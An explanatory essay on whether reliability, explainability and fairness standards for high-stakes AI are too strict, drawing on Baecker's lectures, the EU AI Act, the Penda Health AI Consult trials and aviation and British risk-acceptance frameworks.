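# Are trust standards for life-or-death AI too demanding?

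## The demand for very high standards, and the objection to it

A trust standard is the set of conditions that an AI system must meet before people may rely on it for a given use. The conditions can be light for a system that recommends films, but people disagree sharply about how strict they should be for one that diagnoses cancer, drives a car or advises a judge on bail, where lives and liberty are at stake. Some hold that such systems must first reach very high levels of reliability, explainability and fairness. Critics answer that such conditions prevent the use of systems that would save lives.

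One of the most demanding statements of the first view is "What Society Must Require of AI", a lecture by Ronald Baecker, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. He gave it in June 2019, and gave other versions before and after.

### Baecker's position

Baecker divides AI systems by what happens when they err. In the June lecture, he called the mistakes of speech assistants such as Siri, Google's language tools and ordinary image recognition "usually benign" and said that users can correct them by trying again, according to the student newspaper The Varsity's report, *How to trust AI with life-or-death decisions*. He contrasted these systems with what he calls consequential AI, whose mistakes can seriously harm people. The slides for a later version of the lecture, *What Society Must Require from AI* (2020), list eight uses of consequential AI: filtering résumés,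 informing judicial decisions, diagnosing medical conditions, recognising faces in large crowds, caring for old people, driving cars, guiding drones and other autonomous weapons, and tutoring.

Not all of these are matters of life and death, and the distinction depends on how people use the output rather than on the technology. Image recognition is on the harmless list and face recognition in crowds is on the other, though both use much the same methods.

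Baecker wants consequential AI to be competent, dependable and reliable; open, transparent and able to explain itself; responsible and accountable; fair, just and ethical; sensitive, empathetic and compassionate; and trustworthy. He told his audience that this list "seems overwhelming", that it still left out common sense, intuition and discretion, and that it was an "extreme position". He defended it nonetheless: "Society must insist on something like what I have proposed, or refinements of it".

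He argues that doctors, police officers and governments, whose work these systems would take over, answer for their critical decisions and may have to explain the logic behind them. If nobody can follow how a system reached its output, mistakes are hard to detect and correct decisions are hard to justify. His example is a court that uses software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and sets the bond partly on that prediction. A defendant who cannot learn how the software works has no way to challenge it.

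The other reasons concern how the systems perform. In a short essay, *What Society Must Require from AI* (2022), Baecker wrote that machine-learning systems are brittle and often break in situations that differ only trivially from those in their training. He mentions self-driving cars that met strange reflections, kangaroos, or a bicycle with a child on the front handlebars. He also recalls exaggerated claims about IBM Watson's expertise in oncology, and points to discrimination. His slides give figures for COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly labelled 45% of African-Americans as higher risk, against 24% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled 48% of white defendants as lower risk, against 28% of African-Americans.

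Much of this is evidence about systems from 2019 to 2022, and machine learning has changed a great deal since. A hospital committee in 2026 cannot rely on Baecker to show that a particular product is brittle; it has to test the product. The argument from answerability is less dated, because it depends on what a defendant or a patient is owed. Baecker objects to using algorithms before they are ready, not to the technology itself, and he expects them to do most of the driving eventually.

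Near the end of the 2020 slides, Baecker lists two objections he foresaw: that perfection is unrealistic, and that humans should oversee the AI. He does not answer either objection in the slides.

He could reply to the first objection that he never asked for perfection, since reliability and fairness come in degrees. But he does not say how many missed tumours in a thousand scans would be few enough, or how large a gap between groups would be too large. Without such numbers, a standard drifts towards perfection, because any failure can count as proof that the system is unfit. The Varsity's reporter seems to have understood the lecture as a demand for perfection, and wrote that mistakes in consequential systems "are unacceptable".

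The second objection is that the machine would need fewer of the qualities on the list if it only supplied a prediction and a person supplied the judgement, sympathy and accountability. How well this works depends on the person. People tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which psychologists call automation bias, and an overseer who cannot tell how the output was produced has little basis for questioning it. Oversight can reduce the demands on the software, but somebody still has to check how well the person and the software perform together.

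### Which demands can serve as conditions for approval

In the abstract for an earlier version at Oxford, *What Society Must Require from AI*, Baecker (2019) hoped his list would help researchers choose problems and help policy makers and citizens decide when and how to deploy AI. The list can be as ambitious as he likes as a research programme, but a condition for approval must also allow two assessors with the same evidence to reach the same verdict, and allow a developer to find out beforehand what would count as passing.

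Four of the demands can meet that requirement.

- Reliability: assessors can count errors on cases that resemble those the system will meet in use.
- Explainability: they can give users the explanation and see whether it helps them to catch wrong outputs.
- Fairness: they can compare error rates between groups, as the COMPAS figures do, although they must first agree on which rates matter.
- Accountability: this belongs to the arrangements around the software, and assessors can check whether a named person or firm must answer for harm and whether the records would let anyone trace what happened.

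Empathy and compassion are traits of human character. If the words refer to feelings, no accepted test shows whether a machine has them, and in the slides Baecker only asks whether an algorithm can feel compassion. If they refer to behaviour, such as a considerate tone towards a frightened patient, assessors can test for it, but they would only be testing manners. Baecker also objects to chatbots that conceal that they are algorithms, and a rule that rewarded the appearance of compassion would encourage a similar pretence. The absence of compassion may be a good reason to keep a task entirely in human hands, such as some care of old people, but a regulator cannot use it to decide which of two diagnostic systems to approve.

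The emphasis in one version of Baecker's talk *What Society Must Require from AI* comes close to this division. The undated abstract in the speakers' list of the ACM, the computing society, mentions empathy and compassion but stresses honesty, reliability, explainability, fairness and accountability. Honesty is easy to check, at least in the sense of an AI disclosing that it is a machine.

People use "explainability" to mean different things, so discussing it requires three more terms. A black box is a system whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even if they can measure how often it is right. The usual example is a large neural network, because anyone with access can print out its numerical weights but cannot learn from them why it produced an output. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. One example is a score sheet that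 adds points for age, blood pressure and earlier illness, which a nurse can total by hand. A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output, produced afterwards by a second method, such as a coloured overlay on an X-ray marking the regions that supposedly mattered most. It may not match how the black box actually reached the output. Researchers disagree about whether a standard should require an interpretable model, accept a post hoc explanation or require neither.

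### False approval and false rejection

Whoever decides whether to approve an AI system can make two kinds of error. A false approval allows a system that does more harm than what it replaces. A false rejection blocks or delays a system that would have done more good than the alternative, whether that is a human expert, a simpler tool or no service at all.

Critics of high standards base their case on the second error. Doctors miss diagnoses and drivers kill people now, with no AI involved. If a system would have prevented some of those deaths, critics argue, the authority that refuses it is as responsible for them as it would be for deaths caused by a bad system. The harm a standard prevents is therefore not enough to justify it. On this view, the first objection Baecker foresees concerns lives as well as feasibility, because people may die while a regulator waits for a level of performance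 that their present doctors do not reach either.

The two errors are linked because evidence is imperfect. In an invented example, a regulator is judging 200 diagnostic systems. Half would save one more life per 1,000 patients than present practice, and half would save one fewer. The regulator does not know which are which. It has one trial of each system, and the results scatter around the true figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one life per 1,000. The table shows the expected errors under three rules.

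| Rule for approval (invented example) | Harmful systems approved, of 100 | Beneficial systems refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The trial shows any net saving of lives | 16 | 16 |
| The trial shows a net saving of at least one life per 1,000 | 2 | 50 |
| Any net saving, in a trial with four times as many patients | 2 | 2 |

With the same trials, the stricter rule cuts false approvals from 16 to 2 and raises false rejections from 16 to 50. Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Larger trials reduce both, because quadrupling the number of patients halves the scatter, but they take longer, and delay also does harm.

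The example also assumes that the condition for approval is related to harm, as a requirement to save lives clearly is. If the regulator instead required compassion, and no system could show it, there would be no false approvals, but the regulator would also reject all 100 beneficial systems. Anyone who applied Baecker's whole list literally, as a requirement for approval, would get the same result.

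None of this shows that any actual standard is too strict. The objection holds only if the blocked system would have done more good than harm, and this has to be established with evidence. A vendor who says that people are dying because of the delay is assuming that the trial will favor the system. Baecker's account of Watson in oncology is a reason not to accept that assumption just because a vendor is confident.

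### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires less than Baecker does. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which come in two classes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by one of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

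The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers, the firms that develop such systems or have them developed, to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", so it need not be zero. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. These thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the article gives no figures for them.

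The European Commission's *Article 13* requires transparency towards deployers, meaning the hospital or agency that uses the system. They must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe features that help to explain an output only "where applicable", and performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so a black box could meet these requirements. *Recital 72*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act, gives the opacity and complexity of certain systems as a reason for requiring transparency, but does not treat opacity as grounds for excluding them.

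artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and it mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions. The Act also requires providers to look for and correct biases that could endanger health or lead to discrimination. These duties cover most of the testable part of Baecker's list in a weaker form, but they don't cover empathy or compassion.

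The Act's drafters were also accused of being too strict. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the Act was still being negotiated, called the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable and supported amendments to introduce reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. The original draft required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. The adopted article refers to the "relevant" residual risk of each hazard, and covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design or information. It does not mention the lives that a refused system might have saved, though "acceptable" leaves an assessor some room to consider them.

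As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. Legislators said the delay was needed because the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that were to supervise firms were late, not because the requirements were too high.

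The later date applies to medical devices. The Omnibus removed machinery from the part of Annex I to which the high-risk duties apply directly, but left the two EU regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) there. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, therefore remains high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Two provisions may soften this. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas. A model of device lawfully on the market before 2 August 2028 can also stay on sale without meeting the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Until the high-risk duties apply,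 a hospital committee in the EU that is considering such a device can count on its having been assessed under device law, but not under the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

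## Choosing what to compare the system with

We can judge whether a trust standard is too demanding only if we know what would happen without the system (the comparator). A rule that software must find nine in ten tumours may be lax in a teaching hospital but far too strict in a district with no radiologist.

### One system, four comparators

In a hypothetical example, software examines 1,000 children with fever and decides which of them to send to hospital. Of these children, 50 have a serious infection. The software misses 10 of the 50 and unnecessarily sends 90 of the other 950 to hospital.

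| Who would decide without the software (invented figures) | Serious infections missed, of 50 | Unnecessary referrals, of 950 | Effect of using the software instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best specialist | 4 | 40 | 6 more missed, 50 more unnecessary referrals |
| The average practitioner | 13 | 90 | 3 fewer missed, no change in referrals |
| A tired practitioner at night | 20 | 120 | 10 fewer missed, 30 fewer unnecessary referrals |
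| Nobody | 50 | 0 | 40 fewer missed, 90 more unnecessary referrals |

The software is the same in every row, but a hospital with the specialist on duty should refuse it, a clinic with an average practitioner has a modest reason to use it, and the night shift has a strong reason. The last row is less clear-cut because 40 more sick children reach a hospital, but 90 families make a needless journey. Those journeys matter if the hospital is a day away and charges for the visit. Finding the infections also achieves little if the hospital has no beds.

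Which row applies depends on who would actually make the decision. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, propose comparing a medical system with the "best, reasonably available" human. Even the best clinician needs time off, so her accuracy cannot be the standard for decisions she would never have made. Requiring the best available human also prevents a hospital from making the software look good by comparing it with a poor clinician when a better one is available.

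"Reasonably available" can hide a political choice. A district may have no practitioner because the government does not pay for one, and if the software budget would cover a nurse's salary, the software should be compared with a nurse. Advice to patients also depends on the comparison chosen. Commenting on 2026 studies of how well chatbots help the public, UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* advises patients not to use publicly available language models for diagnosis or triage for now, because human clinicians still do better in real situations. That is a good reason for someone who can see a clinician, but for someone who cannot, the relevant comparison is with what that person would do unaided. A chatbot that does worse than a clinician might do better or worse than that.

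### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinical officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green tick means the model found no problem, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up gives a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision, so the comparison is with the same kind of clinician working without the tool.

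Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. By their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

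Korom and colleagues also calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together the two figures imply that the panel saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it. The patients' alternative was a clinician without the tool, and the clinicians with it did better. Anyone who instead compared the service with the panel's idea of good care would reject it for treatment errors in about half of its visits, even though the panel's physicians were never going to treat these patients.

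The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The panel judged written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only moderately better than chance. Penda's managers also coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their peers in acting on red alerts, so the main comparison was between clinicians who had both the tool and the coaching and clinicians who had neither. In the month before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

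Better notes and decisions also don't necessarily make patients healthier. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the patients Penda reached in the tool's group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, accepted by *Nature Medicine* in June 2026), made patients' recovery its main test. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool's group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment reversed the difference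 between the groups, probably because they drew their patients from the clinics in very different proportions. For example, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group and 9% in the other.

The trial's expert reviewers, like the earlier panel, preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. The University of Birmingham put this result in the title of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, although the trial had not shown an improvement in its main outcome.

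The trial also offers some evidence about tired practitioners. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a heart defect in an infant, which she "would have missed on any other day". Stories like hers suggest that the tool matters most when a clinician is not at her best. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect differed between day and night. However, with only 196 treatment failures, they could have missed a moderate difference, and a night shift is a rough measure of tiredness.

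It is also hard to show an improvement at Penda. It already audits its clinicians' work, and before it used language models it had built a simpler tool, decision trees, into its electronic record. Within a year of introducing them, alongside other efforts to improve quality, Penda raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues think a clinic without such arrangements might gain more from AI Consult. That is plausible, but decision trees might give such a clinic most of the same gain.

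The standard of comparison can also change. Robert Korom of Penda told Time that the results of the first study had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda", and that Penda probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without AI Consult. The next version will then have to improve on clinicians who already use the tool. Penda raised its standard because clinicians made better decisions with the tool, before anyone had shown that patients recovered more often.

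A committee that required proof of fewer treatment failures would have to reject AI Consult for now, and proving fewer deaths or hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients. Requiring such proof seems too strict for a tool that costs about four US cents per patient in model fees and leaves the decision to a clinician, and reviewers have traced no serious harm to it. It would not be too strict for software that treated patients by itself. The trial did not test that use and was too small to detect rare harms, and its reviewers judged 4.2% of 1,000 outputs attached to red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

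### Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

Choosing what to compare the system with does not settle whether the system should only match it or outperform it. Philosophers call this the double-standard debate, and most of it has been about transparency.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people ask more of algorithms than they could get from human beings. They write that much human decision-making is opaque too, and that the demand for explainable AI may rest on an exaggerated idea of how well people can account for their decisions. They would ask both humans and algorithms to explain decisions in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett associates with the "intentional stance". A judge who refuses bail might say that the defendant missed two earlier hearings, and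 nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain. On this view, a court should want similar reasons from software and does not need an account of its internal architecture.

Psychological research gives this diagnosis some support. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society, think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

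Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to think AI should be more transparent. Someone could accept the first premise and still doubt the second. If judges often give poor reasons, that may be grounds for demanding better ones from judges as well as from AI. And if engineers can easily get more information from a machine than anyone can get from a person, it is not obvious why a regulator should require only as much as a person can give.

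According to Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that there may be a double standard and hold that it is appropriate. One reason to hold AI to a higher standard is that engineers need to be able to trace and repair malfunctions. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty road. Being told that the car mistook a shadow for a child may satisfy the passenger, but it doesn't help an engineer find the faulty sensor or line of code in the rest of the fleet. Human drivers can't be repaired in that way, so we don't need the corresponding explanation from them. This is a strong case for giving investigators access to a system's design, but a weaker one for giving every patient or passenger a technical account.

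Ross thinks that both sides have chosen the wrong comparator. They compare AI with people making ordinary decisions, who are expected to give reasons that others can understand. Patients do not expect this of a medical specialist, because they would need years of training to follow her full reasoning, and it is reasonable for them to defer to her. Ross concludes that it can sometimes be reasonable to rely on an opaque system too, if something other than transparency shows that it deserves trust. One weakness of the analogy is that other specialists can follow the specialist's reasoning and correct her, whereas there may be nobody who can follow a black box, in which case evidence of its performance has to replace their checks.

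Mainz and colleagues argue that medical AI may sometimes be held to a lower standard of accuracy than doctors. Their first reason is that if a slightly less accurate system is much cheaper, a health service can spend the savings on other patients and may produce more health overall. They add that the system must not be too inaccurate and that the savings must go to benefits of comparable weight. On many moral views, a hospital may not leave more cancers undetected to treat broken ankles better, however many patients with broken ankles would benefit.

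Their second reason is speed, which they illustrate with sepsis, an extreme and often fatal reaction to infection. In their hypothetical case, doctors and an AI system each assess 100 patients. The doctors are right about 90, with five missed cases and five false alarms. The system is right about only 80, with ten missed cases and ten false alarms, but it gives its results hours earlier. Fifteen of the doctors' patients die, five because the doctors missed the sepsis and ten because they recognised it too late. Only ten of the system's patients die, all of them missed cases. Mainz and colleagues limit the argument to situations in which delay is very dangerous and unnecessary treatment does little harm. They think giving a patient unnecessary antibiotics and fluids does that patient little harm.

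The example assumes that every patient the system identifies early survives, which no hospital could count on, but it is still a good warning against choosing the wrong measure. Fewer patients die with the system than with the doctors, so a regulator who approved it would be holding both to the same standard, only judging them by survival instead of accuracy. The argument from cost, by contrast, requires a lower standard, because some patients accept a worse diagnosis so that others can benefit.

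### Reasons to ask more of a machine

Copies of the same software share the same faults, so a model that misreads one kind of scan will misread it in every hospital that uses the model, whereas a doctor with that weakness harms only her own patients. If the model and the doctors it replaces make equally many errors, the expected harm is the same, so shared faults alone do not justify requiring a lower error rate from the model. They do justify requiring better evidence of its error rate, because a regulator's misjudgements of a thousand doctors partly cancel out, while a misjudgement of one model affects everybody who depends on it. Requiring a lower error rate is reasonable where simultaneous failures do extra damage, for example by sending a hospital more emergencies than it can treat.

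All copies of an AI system also share its repairs, so a fault can be corrected faster than any training course could change the habits of dozens of clinicians. In the first month at Penda, AI Consult became too slow for many clinicians at once, because response times rose with the number of simultaneous requests. Testing before the launch had not revealed the problem. Engineers then rewrote the code and brought the average response time to under three seconds.

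Accountability is a different kind of reason. Nobody can strike software off a medical register, and Baecker objects to handing critical decisions to something that is not accountable for them. But the law can hold a manufacturer or hospital responsible instead. If neither accepts responsibility, people who are harmed have nobody to turn to, even if the system makes fewer errors. Leaving a clinician in charge, as Penda does, makes it clear who is responsible for the decision, although managers can weaken her independence. Penda's clinicians were free to overrule AI Consult, but they knew that their managers tracked how often they left a red alert unresolved.

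Consent and the distribution of risk more directly affect how much safety a regulator should require. A passenger in a self-driving car has chosen the ride and gets something in return for the risk, while a pedestrian hasn't chosen the risk and may gain nothing from it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and that self-driving cars would kill 25 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 75. The cars would meet a standard based only on total deaths, even though they would kill ten more pedestrians a year, none of whom agreed to the risk.

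Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, so the lack of consent alone does not distinguish the machine from a human driver. The objection is to moving risk from people who benefit to people who do not. A standard can prevent this by also requiring that people who have not consented be no worse off than they would be with the comparator.

Autonomous weapons are the extreme case, since the people they target have not consented and the benefit goes to their enemy. Comparing the errors that software and soldiers make per attack would miss any change in the number of attacks, and an army that no longer risks its own soldiers may attack more often. If the software halved the number of civilians killed per attack but the army attacked three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by half. The comparison therefore has to be with the whole campaign that the army would have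 fought without the weapon.

AI Consult raises this problem least, because the patients who bear the risk also stand to benefit. Patients in the randomised trial also gave written consent. Those in the earlier study had agreed to the use of their data for research, and the ethics committee did not require separate consent.

### What public demands are evidence of

Many people would require self-driving cars to be far safer than the average driver. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants in total. Preregistered means that the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data.

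In the first study, 1,745 Americans said how safe a driver would have to be for them to accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver for a ride-sharing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. A 10% improvement is the lowest threshold in a RAND Corporation model of how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer cars. Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and those who thought more highly of their own driving required the self-driving car to be safer.

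The 66% is weaker evidence of vanity than it seems. Participants could not rate themselves worse than average on the scale, and Shariff and colleagues suspect that many misread it as a ranking. Most people can also be safer than the mean if a minority of bad drivers causes a large share of accidents. The second study, with 896 Americans, avoided these problems by asking participants what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, but half of all drivers cannot be in the top quarter. Participants again demanded more of self-driving cars than of human drivers.

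In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, for example as drivers. These participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also lowered their demands on human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

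This result makes the public's demands harder to dismiss. If people wanted very safe cars only because they overrated their own driving, correcting that mistake should have lowered the demand. Something else must sustain it, and the surveys do not show whether that is a bias or a good reason. Shariff and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from things that are supposed to protect us. In an earlier experiment they describe, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. This preference is an error if only the total risk matters. It could be justified if being injured by a safety device is worse than going unprotected, but the injury would have to be at least a hundred times worse.

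These demands are also a poor guide to a safety threshold because they can change quickly. The American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Shariff and colleagues mention publicity about fatal Tesla and Uber crashes as a likely cause, but a few crashes are weak evidence of how often such cars crash. Participants in the third study answered in May 2018, and most of them had to imagine the cars, so their exact thresholds should carry little weight in 2026.

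Public opinion is better evidence about values, such as how much worse it is to harm a bystander than a passenger, than about how dangerous a system is. It also affects what a standard can achieve, since a safe car saves nobody if people refuse to ride in it. But the surveys asked participants which cars they would get into themselves. Someone can refuse to ride in a car without wanting to ban others from riding in it. A regulator also has to decide what other passengers may choose and what risks pedestrians must accept.

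## How safety-critical engineering decides how much risk to accept

For decades, engineers who design aircraft, railways and chemical plants have set standards for life-or-death technology that do not require zero risk. The more harm a failure would do, the rarer it must be. In some fields, engineers also consider the benefits of the activity and the cost of making it safer.

### Severity and probability in aviation

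*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. The manufacturer lists possible failures, works out how each would affect the aircraft and the people in it, and assigns it a severity class. The class determines the highest probability allowed for that failure.

| Severity class | What the failure does | Highest permitted probability per flight hour, roughly |
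|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from the accident record. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted all the systems together to cause no more than one accident in 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of that total,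 or one accident in a billion hours.

A hypothetical fleet shows that the accepted risk is not zero. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. One type of failure at the catastrophic limit has about a 9% chance of happening in that time. With 100 such types of failure, all exactly at the limit, the fleet could have about nine fatal accidents on average and still meet the numerical limits.

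Nobody can fly a billion hours to check such a figure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA tells manufacturers to look for common causes that could disable both sensors. Two copies of the same AI model would fail this check because they share the same faults.

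The FAA also treats the numbers as an aid to judgement. Meeting them is some evidence that a design complies, but it may not be enough. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that it's extremely rare. The FAA also doesn't require a probability where nobody can work one out. It exempts emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment from the limits because evacuations vary too much, and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. A regulator could do the same for an AI system whose failure rate nobody can estimate, but only if engineers know which design features make its failures less likely.

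A hospital committee can adopt the principle that worse failures must be rarer, but it should be careful about adopting aviation's figures. An aircraft whose systems all work will almost certainly land safely, so when a fault causes a crash, it harms people who were otherwise safe. A patient with an undiagnosed tumour is already in danger, and software that misses one tumour in ten may leave such patients much better off. A limit of one in a billion would be absurd for missed tumours, but less so for a radiotherapy software fault that gives a patient a fatal overdose, because the patient would have been safe from that harm without the fault.

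### Three bands of risk

The aviation limits depend on severity alone, and a manufacturer cannot relax them by showing that its aircraft is especially useful. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes benefit into account. In 1992 it published a way of judging the risks of nuclear power stations, which divided risks into three regions, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* recounts. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extended the scheme to hazards in general and gave yearly figures for an individual's risk of death:

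- **Unacceptable:** more than 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in a million. People may run the risk in return for a benefit if those responsible have assessed it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.
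- **Broadly acceptable:** less than 1 in a million. HSE would not usually press for more, though employers must still take any precaution that is reasonably practicable.

The upper limit protects individuals. Without it, a large enough benefit to everyone else could justify exposing a few people to almost any danger. Below the limit, costs and benefits count for more. HSE gives the example of electricity, which carries an individual risk of death of around one in a million a year but also powers lights, lifts and life-support machines, and prevents many more deaths than it causes.

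HSE calls the figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate at work was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE also found that public concern often matters more than the average risk to an individual. It therefore proposed a separate limit for disasters at major industrial sites, where an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

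A fixed upper limit on risk has a weakness when the existing option already exceeds it. In an invented example, villagers cross a river on a ferry that drowns 1 in 2,000 of them a year, and an automated ferry would drown 1 in 8,000. The automated ferry exceeds HSE's limit for the public, but refusing it would leave the villagers with four times the risk. HSE's allowance for exceptional reasons could cover this case, but a regulator who copied the limit without the allowance would falsely reject the automated ferry.

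The scheme is still in use. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing the guidelines its inspectors use to judge precautions, but said it did not intend to change the principles of the three bands.

### When a safeguard costs too much

Most decisions fall in the tolerable band, where the test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British law mostly uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which amounts to the same test. The Court of Appeal set out its meaning in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which, according to HSE, concerned whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and could leave out the precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

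ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Arup's *Independent Reporter* (2025), an engineering consultancy's review for the rail regulator and Network Rail, explains that an ordinary analysis favours a precaution only if its benefits exceed its costs, while ALARP requires the firm to take the precaution unless its costs grossly exceed its benefits.

No court has said how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), from Britain's Office of Rail and Road (ORR), gives a rule of thumb from HSE's evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Where workers are at risk, a firm should spend up to three times the benefit. Where the public is at risk, the limit is twice the benefit if the risk is low and ten times if it is high.

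A hypothetical safeguard costs £3 million and prevents half a death over a system's 25-year life. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1 million, a third of the cost. The official British value for rail in 2024 was £2,467,000, which raises the benefit to about £1.23 million and makes the cost-to-benefit ratio about 2.4. (The Rail Safety and Standards Board updated the value again in 2025–26, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*.) The table applies the 2024 value to two sites where members of the public are at risk.

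| Invented example | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 500 | 500,000 |
| Each person's yearly risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths in 25 years without the safeguard | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Expected deaths in 25 years with it | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Ratio above which the cost is grossly disproportionate | 10 | 2 |
| Result | Required | May be refused |

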